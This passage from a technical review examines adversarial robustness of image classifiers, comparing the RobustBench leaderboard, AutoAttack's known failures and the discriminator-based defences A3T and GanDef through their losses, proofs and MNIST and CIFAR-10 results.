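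The remaining robustness came from the inaccuracy of the search, so a better generator and a more thorough search might well weaken the defence. The 55% figure is only an upper bound on accuracy under attack, because it comes from one attack with an approximate gradient. A related defence, PixelDefend, cleans images with a different kind of generative model and had a claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of 0.031 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. A similar attack reduced that accuracy to 9%, and adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust.

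### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench ranks published models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and corrects the figure when somebody finds a stronger attack. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model for perturbations of up to 8/255, on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, had 93.68% natural accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. That model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. TRADES ranks 67th with 53.08% robust accuracy, and the model of Mądry and colleagues ranks 79th with 44.04%.

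The leading method on the leaderboard is still adversarial training, now on a far larger scale. The top network, a WideResNet-94-16, was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The best 2023 entry to use this approach had a smaller network and 50 million synthetic images, and reached 71.07% robust accuracy. A new loss term therefore has to be compared with a baseline that uses the same network and data, because changing either can affect the result more than the term does. The leaderboard has no entry for A3T, GanDef or Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning, so it provides no independent check on them.

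Robust models have recovered a good deal of natural accuracy, but robustness still reduces it. The leaderboard's only normally trained network has 94.78% natural accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Its natural accuracy is one point above the leader's, but it is a much smaller model, so this gap understates the loss. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with normally trained ones of the same or similar architecture and still finds a substantial loss of natural accuracy.

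AutoAttack appears to be accurate on ordinary adversarially trained networks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a separately developed attack, BETA, matches it on CIFAR-10. Its known failures on the leaderboard mostly involve a component added to a network. In three such cases, AutoAttack showed an improvement in robust accuracy where a stronger attack showed a loss. Two of them involve MeanSparse, an operator inserted into an already trained network. Adding it to the leading model raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack that accounted for the operator's misleading gradients gave 73.10%. On another model, the AutoAttack figure rose from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the stronger attack gave 68.94%. In the third case, another defence attached a block based on differential equations to a model with 66.56% robust accuracy. AutoAttack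 gave 71.28%, but perturbations copied from the original model reduced this to 64.20%. The accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when an evaluator restarted Square Attack 30 times, and an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defence reduced a different network of the same type to 0.16%.

AutoAttack is also slow on large networks, so researchers may be tempted to run a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omits one of the four attacks and uses a quarter of the test images. Its figures are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, for both the baselines and the new method. This difference has little effect on comparisons within one paper, but it can change the ranking of models if a reader compares figures across papers.

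## A3T, a discriminator on a hidden layer

A3T, short for Adversarially Augmented Adversarial Training, is the simplest complete example of a discriminator used as a regulariser. Erraqabi and colleagues published it in 2018, two years before AutoAttack, and presented it as a proof of concept on MNIST. (A later method, *A3T: Accuracy Aware Adversarial Training* (2022), has the same abbreviation, but it concerns the treatment of misclassified examples during adversarial training.)

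### The split network and its three losses

A3T splits an ordinary classifier at a chosen hidden layer. The layers up to and including that one form the encoder $E$, which turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $z = E(x)$. The remaining layers form the residual classifier $R$, which turns $z$ into class probabilities, so the original classifier is $R(E(x))$. A discriminator $D$ also takes $z$ and returns the probability that $z$ came from a natural example.

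Erraqabi and colleagues used a fully connected network with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units and attached the discriminator to the second of these. With 784 input pixels and ten classes, the encoder has about 533,000 weights and the residual classifier 34,000, so the discriminator can influence 94% of the weights. The discriminator has a single hidden layer of 128 units and uses 50% dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step.

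Write $x'$ for the FGSM example computed from $x$, and $P(y|x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class $y$. For one such pair, the three losses are

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\alpha\log P(y|x) - (1-\alpha)\log P(y|x'),$$

$$L_{\text{disc}} = -\log D(E(x)) - \log\big(1-D(E(x'))\big),$$

$$L_{\text{enc}} = -\beta\log D(E(x')).$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, divides the classification loss between the natural and the adversarial example. With $\alpha = 1$ the classifier never trains on the label of a perturbed picture, and with $\alpha = \tfrac12$ the first loss is ordinary adversarial training. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the encoder has to hide the perturbation. Each loss updates only some of the weights:

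| Loss | Encoder | Residual classifier | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{\text{class}}$ | updates | updates | no effect |
| $L_{\text{disc}}$ | no effect | no effect | updates |
| $L_{\text{enc}}$ | updates | no effect | no effect |

The gradient of $L_{\text{enc}}$ has to pass backwards through the discriminator to reach the encoder, but it does not update the discriminator's weights. If it did, the easiest way to lower this loss would be to make the discriminator label everything natural.

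The loss $L_{\text{enc}}$ includes only the adversarial example, so it pushes adversarial features towards natural ones with no direct effect on the natural features. This seems sensible, since the natural features already support accurate classification. They can still shift, because the same encoder produces both sets. In domain-adversarial training, by contrast, the feature extractor is trained to fool the domain classifier on both populations.

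### One training step in numbers

At each iteration, the training procedure passes a batch of natural images through the network, computes an FGSM example for each image using the current weights, and passes these examples through too. It then updates the discriminator once and the classifier once. Erraqabi and colleagues considered several discriminator updates per classifier update, as in some GANs, but found that one was enough.

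Suppose the batch contains a handwritten 3. The classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the natural picture and 0.4 on the FGSM version. The discriminator gives the natural feature a 0.7 chance of being natural and the adversarial feature a 0.2 chance. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and $\beta = 1$, the values that Erraqabi and colleagues used, the losses are

$$L_{\text{class}} = \tfrac12(0.11) + \tfrac12(0.92) = 0.51,$$

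$$L_{\text{disc}} = -\log 0.7 - \log 0.8 = 0.36 + 0.22 = 0.58,$$

$$L_{\text{enc}} = -\log 0.2 = 1.61.$$

Training updates the residual classifier's weights to reduce a loss of 0.51, the discriminator's to reduce a loss of 0.58, and the encoder's to reduce the sum $0.51 + 1.61 = 2.12$. At this point, most of the encoder's loss comes from the discriminator.

Suppose that later in training the discriminator gives the adversarial feature a 0.5 chance of being natural. The encoder's loss has fallen from 1.61 to 0.69, while the discriminator's loss on the same feature has risen from 0.22 to 0.69. The changes differ in size because $L_{\text{enc}}$ uses the standard replacement for the original GAN generator loss, $-\log D$ instead of $\log(1-D)$. With respect to the discriminator's raw score, before conversion to a probability, $-\log D$ has a slope of $-(1-D)$, or −0.8 when $D = 0.2$. The original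 loss has a slope of $-D$, or −0.2. The replacement therefore gives the encoder a gradient four times as large when the discriminator is ahead.

The encoder can get its loss below 0.69. If the discriminator gave the adversarial feature a 0.9 chance of being natural, the loss would be 0.11. Training can therefore push the encoder to overshoot and produce adversarial features that look more typical of natural pictures than the natural ones do. The discriminator's next update corrects this. Once the two sets of features have the same distribution, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so this loss gives the encoder no gradient even though its value is still 0.69.

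Erraqabi and colleagues also relate the method to a regulariser by Achille and Soatto, which removes from the features any information about a nuisance, an input variation irrelevant to the task. The connection is exact when the mixture is balanced and the discriminator is optimal. The information that a feature carries about its source label then equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the natural and adversarial features. In the example, the discriminator's average loss over the two features is 0.29. If that were typical of all pictures, the features would carry at least $0.69 - 0.29 = 0.40$ nats about the source, out of a possible 0.69.

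### The MNIST results

Erraqabi and colleagues trained the same network in four ways and tested each version on natural digits and on FGSM examples at a budget of 0.1. They do not state the pixel scale, which is usually 0 to 1 for MNIST. A2T is the version trained with the discriminator but without the labels of the adversarial examples.

| Training | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (FGSM) |
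|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0 | 98.18% | 25.37% |
| Adversarial training | ½ | 0 | 98.89% | 94.45% |
| A2T | 1 | 1 | 97.77% | 89.74% |
| A3T | ½ | 1 | 98.72% | 96.10% |

The A2T row is the most informative because it suggests that hiding the perturbation from a discriminator can account for most of the gain from adversarial training. Adversarial training raises accuracy under FGSM by 69 points over plain training, and A2T gets 64 of those points without training the classifier on the correct label of a perturbed picture. A2T saves no computation, though, because the discriminator still needs fresh FGSM examples for every batch.

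Nothing in A2T's losses rules out the swap of cats and dogs described earlier, which would have kept accuracy under attack low. Such swaps were not common, plausibly because a small perturbation often leaves a digit's features closer to natural examples of its own class than to those of any other, so the easiest way to make them look natural is to move them back towards their own class. A2T still makes nearly twice as many errors under attack as adversarial training does (10.26% against 5.55%), and swaps may explain part of that gap. This is a guess, because Erraqabi and colleagues do not break the errors down. Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues later used a discriminator for each class in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*.

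Adding the discriminator to adversarial training has a much smaller effect. Accuracy under FGSM rises from 94.45% to 96.10%, which is about 30% fewer errors on MNIST's 10,000 test digits, while natural accuracy falls by 0.17 points. The gain under FGSM is too large to be explained by the choice of test digits, but the results come from ten training runs, and Erraqabi and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied.

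One likely reason for the small gain is that adversarial training already brings natural and perturbed features closer together, as the discriminator is meant to do. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained small fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, with and without FGSM examples. They measured the distance between the natural and perturbed features in the last hidden layer using the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of points without training a discriminator. At a perturbation budget of 0.125 on the 0-to-1 scale, the squared discrepancy was 0.034 for the undefended network and 0.009, nearly three quarters lower, for the network trained on FGSM examples. The loss used in that training had no term that acted directly on the features.

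Erraqabi and colleagues plot the discriminator's accuracy during A3T training, but they did not train a fresh discriminator on the finished features, so it is unclear from the paper how invariant the features became. The discriminator was also fairly weak, because it used dropout and was updated only once per step.

### Two budgets

The experiment's description gives a budget of 0.25 for generating adversarial examples, but the results table gives 0.1. Erraqabi and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have trained at 0.25 and tested at 0.1, or one of the numbers may be a mistake.

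The 25.37% accuracy that Erraqabi and colleagues report for plain training fits a test at a budget of 0.1 much better than one at 0.25. Ismalej and colleagues' undefended networks had 29.6% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.063 and 3.8% at 0.125, both on the 0-to-1 scale. The comparison is rough because those networks were smaller and had far less training data.

The training budget is harder to determine and matters more. Mądry and colleagues considered FGSM a reasonable attack to train on when the budget is small, because the loss is then often close to linear around the picture and FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD. But the MNIST networks they trained on FGSM at a budget of 0.3 had no robustness to PGD, and a training budget of 0.25 would be uncomfortably close to that. If A3T trained at 0.1, its robustness is more likely to be real.

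### What a test with FGSM alone can hide

All three defended versions in the table were trained and tested on FGSM examples. Under those conditions, the encoder can do well by becoming insensitive to small perturbations, which is the aim, or by learning gradient masking, so that FGSM's single step produces a harmless perturbation. Both lower the classification loss on adversarial examples and make the perturbation easier to hide from the discriminator, which receives adversarial features only from FGSM.

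Masking of this kind is common in FGSM training, where it is called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a run of plain FGSM training in which accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch (one pass through the training data), while the network still resisted FGSM. Accuracy under FGSM can even rise sharply during the collapse, according to *SORA* (2026). *SORA* also credits Wong and colleagues (2020) with showing that a random starting point for the FGSM step can prevent catastrophic overfitting, but A3T's attack has no random start. This doesn't prove that A3T's networks overfitted in this way, but the results table could have looked much the same if they had.

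Even without such a collapse, FGSM overstates robustness, as it did on CIFAR-10. The MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, trained on PGD with a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, had 95.6% accuracy under FGSM and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. That 6.3-point gap is almost four times the improvement A3T reports over adversarial training.

A follow-up from the same Montreal institute also raises doubt about how much such comparisons on MNIST can show. In *Fortified Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) placed small autoencoders inside a classifier and trained them to turn the features of a perturbed picture back into those of its natural original. They reported 98.34% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.1, compared with 96.10% for A3T. But their network was convolutional, which suits images better than a fully connected one, so the comparison is weak evidence about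 the two defences.

Lamb and colleagues also tested a convolutional network under FGSM at a budget of 0.3. Ordinary adversarial training gave it 96.36% accuracy, and adding their autoencoders raised this to 97.97%. But when they used leaky ReLU, an activation function that shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, ordinary adversarial training alone reached 99.2%. They concluded that their own baselines and those in earlier papers had been too weak. Erraqabi and colleagues used leaky ReLU in all four of their networks, so their comparison does not have this flaw. Still, the leaky ReLU result shows that a routine design choice can change accuracy by more than the 1.65 points at stake in that comparison. It also suggests that FGSM was no longer a demanding test, because the convolutional network of Mądry and colleagues scored the same 99.2% on natural digits after ordinary training.

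Lamb and colleagues did run PGD at a budget of 0.1. Their baseline, a convolutional network trained on PGD without autoencoders or a discriminator, had 96.98% accuracy, slightly more than A3T had under the weaker attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing pictures, the same kind of baseline, trained on the attack used to test it, had 86.14% accuracy under FGSM and 77.49% under PGD at that budget.

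A3T's 96.10% is thus a loose upper bound on its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1, and the experiment gives no lower bound. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) proved that no attack at the same budget could cause more than 35% error on an MNIST network with one hidden layer, so that network's robust accuracy is at least 65%.

Erraqabi and colleagues called their experiments preliminary and said that the method still needed tests with other attacks, other settings of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and larger networks and datasets.

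## GanDef, a discriminator on the logits

A year after A3T, Liu and colleagues published GanDef and ran several tests that A3T lacked. They trained on PGD examples instead of FGSM examples, attacked the trained networks with up to 80 PGD steps, and used CIFAR-10 as well as MNIST. They also attached the discriminator to the logits, whereas A3T attaches it to a hidden layer.

On both datasets the discriminator therefore receives only ten numbers per picture. The network computes these logits from its hidden features, so they cannot contain more information about the source label than the features do, and hiding the source in them is easier than hiding it in a hidden layer. It is also sufficient, because the predicted class depends only on the logits. The logits still contain more information than the prediction. For example, a perturbation that lowers the network's confidence in "cat" without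 changing the predicted class also changes the logits, and the discriminator can learn to detect that change.

### The game and the training loop

Let $x$ be a picture from a mixture of natural and adversarial examples, $y$ its correct class, $s$ its source label and $z$ its logits. The classifier $C$ and the discriminator $D$ play

$$\min_C\max_D\; J = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_C(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_D(s\mid z)\big],$$

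where $q_C$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class and $q_D$ the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct source. The classification term is the ordinary loss of adversarial training on a mixture. The discriminator term is the discriminator's own cross-entropy with a minus sign in front. The discriminator raises $J$ by guessing the source well, and the classifier lowers $J$ by classifying well and by making those guesses worse.

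In each round of training, the algorithm first draws a batch of natural and adversarial examples, attaches the source labels, freezes the classifier and takes a gradient step on the discriminator's weights. It can repeat this several times. Then it draws a new batch, freezes the discriminator and updates the classifier.

The GanDef paper does not describe the discriminator's layers. *ZK-GanDef* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019), a follow-up that trains on random noise, uses a discriminator with hidden layers of 32, 64 and 32 units. That is about 4,600 weights, compared with 3.3 million in GanDef's MNIST classifier. The follow-up also reports that one epoch of GanDef on CIFAR-10 took 258 seconds, compared with 147 for adversarial training without a discriminator. On MNIST the times were 133 and 111 seconds. Such a small network adds very little computation, so the extra time probably goes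 into the discriminator's separate batch, which needs PGD examples of its own.

In practice a weight $\gamma$ multiplies the discriminator term:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_C(y\mid x)\big] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_D(s\mid z)\big].$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is adversarial training on the mixture. Liu and colleagues write that the discriminator becomes more sensitive to the source as $\gamma$ grows, but multiplying a loss by a constant does not change which discriminator minimises it. Raising $\gamma$ instead increases how much classification loss can be traded for hiding the source. The best possible discriminator has a loss between zero and $\log 2$ on a balanced mixture, so hiding the source completely lowers the classifier's objective by at most $0.69\gamma$. A useless network that gives every picture the same logits hides the source perfectly, and its classification loss on ten balanced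 classes is $\log 10$, or 2.30. If $\gamma$ is above 3.3, this network has a lower objective than one that classifies every picture correctly but leaves the source obvious. Liu and colleagues do not report the value of $\gamma$ they used.

### The entropy proof

The theoretical claim is that if the game has a solution where $J = H(Z|X) - H(S)$, the classifier at that solution can defend against adversarial examples. Here $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity, measured in nats.

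$H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the source label before seeing the logits. With equal numbers of natural and adversarial examples, it is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The proof also uses $H(S|Z)$, the uncertainty that remains after seeing the logits. This ranges from 0.69, if the logits are independent of the source, to zero, if they determine it.

$H(Z|X)$, the uncertainty about the logits given the picture, is more awkward. A trained classifier without random components always computes the same logits from the same picture, so no uncertainty is left. For logits stored as ordinary computer numbers, the entropy is exactly zero. This holds for good and bad classifiers alike, so the term as written does not distinguish them. Liu and colleagues justify it by noting that the softmax turns logits into a label and that their training data include labels. They presumably need $H(Y|X)$, the uncertainty about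 the correct class given the picture.

That appears in an earlier, almost identical proof in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, 2016), which the GanDef paper cites. Louppe and colleagues were working on particle physics and wanted classifiers whose output does not depend on poorly known experimental conditions. Their discriminator is trained to infer those conditions from the classifier's output, as GanDef's is trained to infer the source from the logits.

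With $H(Y|X)$ in place of $H(Z|X)$, the argument is short. Hold the classifier fixed. The best discriminator reports the true probability of each source given the logits, and its average loss is then $H(S|Z)$, so $J$ is the classification loss minus $H(S|Z)$. The classification loss cannot be lower than $H(Y|X)$, and it reaches that value only when the classifier gives every class its true probability. If each picture has one unambiguous label, $H(Y|X)$ is zero. Finally, seeing the logits cannot on average make the source more uncertain, so $H(S|Z) \le H(S)$, with equality only when logits and source are independent. Hence

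$$J \;\ge\; H(Y|X) - H(S|Z) \;\ge\; H(Y|X) - H(S).$$

With unambiguous labels and a balanced mixture, the bound is $0 - 0.69 = -0.69$. If a classifier has an average loss of 0.20 and its logits allow 80% certainty about the source, the remaining uncertainty is 0.50 and $J = 0.20 - 0.50 = -0.30$. To reach −0.69, it would have to classify perfectly and its logits would have to contain no information about the source.

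The mathematics is correct, but it rests on strong assumptions. Liu and colleagues assume that both networks can represent any function, and their claim applies only if a solution with this value exists. Louppe and colleagues warn that such a solution may not exist. When the nuisance affects where the correct decision boundary lies, as in their toy example, a classifier can be optimal or independent of the nuisance, but not both. They therefore added a weight to trade off the two goals. They also note that nobody had proved that the algorithm converges when the discriminator takes only a finite number of steps per round.

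For adversarial examples, the two requirements are compatible in principle. A classifier that labelled every picture in the mixture correctly could give all cats one fixed set of logits and all dogs another. Each adversarial example keeps the label of its natural original, so the logits would have the same distribution with and without the attack. But no known classifier is close to that accuracy on CIFAR-10, and GanDef's misclassifies more than half of the pictures under 20-step PGD.

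Like the domain-adaptation bound, the proof is also limited because it assumes a fixed distribution of pictures and covers only the perturbations that the training attack finds.

A more basic problem is that the conclusion doesn't depend on the discriminator. At the bound, the classification term alone requires the correct class for every natural and adversarial example in the mixture. Without the discriminator, a classifier that minimises this term still classifies them all correctly. The proof therefore describes an ideal that plain adversarial training shares. If the discriminator helps, it helps networks that fall short of this ideal, and that has to be tested by experiment.

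### Why independence does not protect the labels

The swap of cats and dogs from the discussion of domain adaptation shows how little the discriminator term guarantees. Take two equally common classes. On natural pictures, the network gives cats the logits $(4, 0)$ and dogs $(0, 4)$, so the correct class has a probability of 0.982. Now compare a network whose logits do not change under attack with one where the attack turns every cat's logits into $(0, 4)$ and every dog's into $(4, 0)$:

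| | Unchanged under attack | Swapped under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on natural examples | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Loss on adversarial examples | 0.018 | 4.018 |
| Average classification loss | 0.018 | 2.018 |
| Best discriminator's loss, $H(S\mid Z)$ | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| $J$ | −0.675 | 1.325 |
| Accuracy under attack | 100% | 0% |

The discriminator is at chance in both networks, so the difference in $J$ comes entirely from the labels of the adversarial examples in the classification term. If the classifier trained only on the labels of natural examples, as in the A2T version of A3T, both networks would have $J = -0.675$, and the game would not favour 100% accuracy under attack over 0%.

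Research on domain adaptation, where the examples from the target domain have no labels, describes several failures of this kind. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) constructs a one-dimensional problem that a single classifier could solve perfectly on both domains. After a transformation aligns the two feature distributions exactly, any classifier with a smaller error on the source domain has a larger error on the target domain. In an example from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), matching the features produces a classifier that is worse than random guessing on the target domain, although training on the source domain alone would have worked. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that, without further assumptions, the observed data may not distinguish the worst outcome from the best.

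GanDef escapes these failures because it trains on the labels of its adversarial examples. (A discriminator that also received the class would notice the swap, which is the approach of Adversarial Feature Desensitization.)

### Unstable training and GanDef V2

Training was unstable with the game as stated. Liu and colleagues plotted accuracy on natural MNIST digits during training for GanDef and three versions of adversarial training. All four ended above 95%, but GanDef's accuracy fluctuated significantly along the way. They thought the discriminator term was too strict, because it pushes the classifier to hide the source in the natural logits as well as the adversarial ones.

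The gradients support this diagnosis. Let $D(z)$ be the discriminator's probability that the logits $z$ came from a natural example, and suppose, as in the A3T example, that it is 0.7 for a natural picture and 0.2 for its adversarial copy. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty on the natural picture is $\log D$, which has a slope of $1-D = 0.3$ with respect to the discriminator's raw score. The penalty on the adversarial copy is $\log(1-D)$, which has a slope of $-D = -0.2$. So the classifier gets a stronger push to make natural pictures look adversarial than to make adversarial pictures look natural. The natural logits already supported accurate classification, and disturbing them would show up in the curve that Liu and colleagues plotted.

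The penalty is also unbounded below, unlike the encoder's loss in A3T, which cannot fall below zero. Against a frozen discriminator, the classifier can keep lowering $\log D$ by making the discriminator more confidently wrong. The two sets of logits may then overshoot and swap places, so the discriminator has to relearn which is which.

The learning rate may have contributed too. *Stabilizing Adversarial Nets With Prediction Methods* (2017) describes a similar game, in which a LeNet classifier had to tell odd from even MNIST digits while an adversary kept it from relying on noise that was more common on the odd ones. With the Adam optimiser at its default learning rate of 0.001, training was unstable unless one network trained against a prediction of the other's next weights. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.0001, the prediction made hardly any difference.

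Liu and colleagues repaired the game by keeping only the adversarial half of the penalty. In GanDef V2 the classifier minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_C(y\mid x)\big] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{adversarial}}\big[-\log q_D(s\mid z)\big],$$

while the discriminator trains on both sources as before. Training became much more stable, accuracy rose on natural examples and under several attacks, and V2 became the standard version, so all the results below are for V2.

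The repair makes GanDef similar to A3T, which also penalises only adversarial examples. But GanDef keeps the original GAN loss, $\log(1-D)$, while A3T uses the replacement, so GanDef's classifier gets a weaker gradient when the discriminator can easily tell adversarial examples from clean ones.

The proof does not directly cover V2, although Liu and colleagues say it is unaffected because the change applies only to the classifier. The proof concerns a single quantity $J$ that one network minimises and the other maximises, and in V2 the two networks no longer share such a quantity. The step from $H(S|Z)$ to $H(S)$ also uses the discriminator's average loss over both sources, not over the adversarial examples alone.

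A different bound gives nearly the same conclusion. Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of the natural and the adversarial logits, and $m$ their average. On a balanced mixture, the best discriminator's loss on the adversarial examples is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[-\log\frac{q}{p+q}\Big] = \log 2 - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),$$

which is largest when the divergence is zero, and that happens only when $p = q$. Perfect concealment is therefore still the ideal. What V2 gives up is a guarantee about the path towards it. In the original game, a small enough step by the classifier against the best discriminator also lowers the value of the game. In V2 it need not, because the step moves the natural logits as well and the penalty no longer takes account of that. In the experiments V2 was nevertheless the more stable of the two.

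### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The MNIST network was LeNet, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 1,024 units, and the CIFAR-10 network had nine convolutional layers. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. Liu and colleagues compared GanDef with three other defences on the same networks: training only on PGD examples, training on a mixture of natural and PGD examples, and logit pairing, which adds a penalty on differences between natural and adversarial logits. The training attack was PGD with 40 steps on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10, and the longest test attacks used 80 and 20 steps, respectively.

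On MNIST the discriminator made no visible difference. All four defences had natural accuracy of about 99%. Under 80-step PGD, accuracy was 95.42% for logit pairing, 94.14% for PGD-only training, 93.99% for the mixture and 93.62% for GanDef. GanDef had the lowest accuracy under all four attacks, though the margins were too small to mean much.

CIFAR-10 is more informative:

| Training | Natural | FGSM | BIM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
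|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.69% | 18.43% | 6.76% | 6.48% | 6.44% |
| PGD only | 82.06% | 56.18% | 49.21% | 51.51% | 48.33% |
| Natural and PGD mixture | 83.70% | 52.21% | 44.39% | 47.11% | 43.48% |
| Logit pairing | 84.21% | 51.63% | 44.09% | 46.53% | 43.28% |
| GanDef | 84.05% | 54.14% | 46.64% | 49.21% | 45.62% |

The fairest comparison is between GanDef and the mixture, since the mixture is GanDef with $\gamma = 0$. The discriminator adds about two points of accuracy under every attack without reducing accuracy on natural examples. This is the best evidence in the paper that the discriminator helps, but it comes from one table, without repeated runs or a measure of variation, and the gain did not extend beyond MNIST.

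Leaving the natural examples out of training improved robustness more than GanDef did. The PGD-only network beat GanDef under all four attacks, by 2.71 points under 20-step PGD, but its natural accuracy was 1.99 points lower. The paper's introduction claims better performance than state-of-the-art adversarial training, but the table supports only the weaker claim in the results section, that GanDef is at the same level.

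GanDef's lead over logit pairing is weak evidence of how well logit pairing works. Training with logit pairing diverged on CIFAR-10 until Liu and colleagues cut the weight of the pairing penalty to 0.01. With so small a penalty, the method is close to plain training on the mixture, and the two rows of the table are almost identical. The comparison also omits TRADES. With $1/\lambda = 3$, TRADES had about the same natural accuracy as GanDef and four points higher accuracy under 20-step PGD at nearly the same budget, but on a different network.

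The attacks behind these figures were reasonable for the time but not especially strong. The iterative attacks beat FGSM, so the obvious warning sign of gradient masking is absent. However, the undefended network kept 6.44% accuracy under 20-step PGD, when a thorough attack at this budget usually leaves such a network with almost none. Accuracy was also still falling as the number of steps rose. The random start is one likely reason. A pixel that starts at one edge of the budget needs eight steps of 2/255 to reach the other edge, so 7-step PGD cannot always get there. On MNIST, where the steps were 0.01, the crossing takes 60 steps, and the shorter attack had 40. All four attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, so gradient masking could cause all of them to miss adversarial examples.

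The two papers also label these results inconsistently. The text of the GanDef paper attributes the 48.33% and 45.62% to the 7-step attack, but its table attributes them to the 20-step attack. In the ZK-GanDef paper, Liu and colleagues reprint the 51.51% and 49.21% as 20-step results and say the PGD-only network was also trained on natural examples. The original table seems more reliable, since extra steps should do more damage and the table lists training on both kinds of example as a separate defence.

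### GanDef-Comb and the 41.7% threshold

GanDef-Comb keeps the discriminator after training and uses it to detect adversarial inputs from their logits. It rejects any input to which the discriminator assigns more than a 50% chance of being adversarial. An operator could change this threshold to reject more or fewer inputs, and Liu and colleagues present this flexibility as the method's main advantage.

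On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy fell from 84.05% to 63.97%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 45.62% to 73.56%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often attacks occur. Let $\rho$ be the share of inputs that are adversarial. GanDef-Comb and the PGD-only network have the same overall accuracy when

$$63.97(1-\rho) + 73.56\rho = 82.06(1-\rho) + 48.33\rho,$$

$$\rho = \frac{82.06-63.97}{(82.06-63.97)+(73.56-48.33)} = \frac{18.09}{43.32} = 0.4176.$$

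This threshold is the 41.7% in the paper's abstract. GanDef-Comb outperforms the PGD-only network only when $\rho$ is above it. The same calculation gives 36.5% if all the attacks are FGSM. Adversarial examples rarely make up two fifths of a system's input, so Liu and colleagues also suggest reading $\rho$ as the relative importance of classifying adversarial examples correctly.

Accuracy has a different meaning here, however. The GanDef paper does not define how it scores a rejected input. The ZK-GanDef paper counts a natural example as a failure if the system misclassifies or rejects it, but an adversarial example as a failure only if the system accepts and misclassifies it. Under this rule, a system that rejects every input has 0% natural accuracy and 100% accuracy under attack. It would beat the PGD-only network once $\rho$ exceeds 61%, and GanDef-Comb once $\rho$ exceeds 71%.

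Random rejection is a fairer baseline. If GanDef rejected 23.9% of all inputs at random instead of consulting the discriminator, natural accuracy would fall to the same 63.97%. Under 20-step PGD, random rejection would remove 23.9% of the classifier's errors and raise accuracy to 58.6%. So of the 28 points that GanDef-Comb gains, 13 come from the scoring rule and 15 from the discriminator. Liu and colleagues do not compare the discriminator with the obvious simple alternative, rejecting any image on which the classifier itself is unsure.

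The scoring rule also makes it possible to work out how many of the classifier's errors the discriminator catches:

| Attack | Classifier wrong | Wrong and accepted | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.86% | 12.39% | 73% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.79% | 19.61% | 61% |
| BIM | 53.36% | 23.98% | 55% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 54.38% | 26.44% | 51% |

The better an attack is at fooling the classifier, the fewer of its successes the discriminator catches, even though none of these attacks is designed to evade the discriminator. This may be because a strong attack produces a confident wrong answer, with logits much like those of a natural image from the wrong class. A weaker attack leaves several classes with similar scores, which is easier to detect.

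These figures also bear on the proof, because they indicate that the CIFAR-10 logits almost certainly still depend on whether an example is natural or adversarial. If the logits were independent of the source, the discriminator would reject both kinds equally often. It rejects at most 36% of natural examples, even if it rejects every one that the classifier gets wrong. Under FGSM, the examples that the classifier gets wrong and the discriminator rejects make up a third of the total. If the discriminator rejects correctly classified adversarial examples at the same rate as correctly classified natural ones, it rejects about 46% of all examples under FGSM.

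On MNIST, adding the discriminator left accuracy on natural, FGSM and BIM examples exactly the same, so it must have rejected almost nothing. Either the logits had become independent of the source or the discriminator was too weak to tell the sources apart, and the paper does not test which. Accuracy under 80-step PGD fell slightly, from 93.62% to 93.38%, which should be impossible if rejecting an adversarial example counts as a success. Perhaps Liu and colleagues ran PGD again for GanDef-Comb, since PGD starts from a random point and produces slightly different images each time.

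The larger problem is that Liu and colleagues describe no attack on the discriminator. All four attacks target only the classifier, so the 73.56% is the accuracy against an attacker who does not know the detector exists. The objection that Liu and colleagues raise to protective shells also applies to GanDef-Comb.

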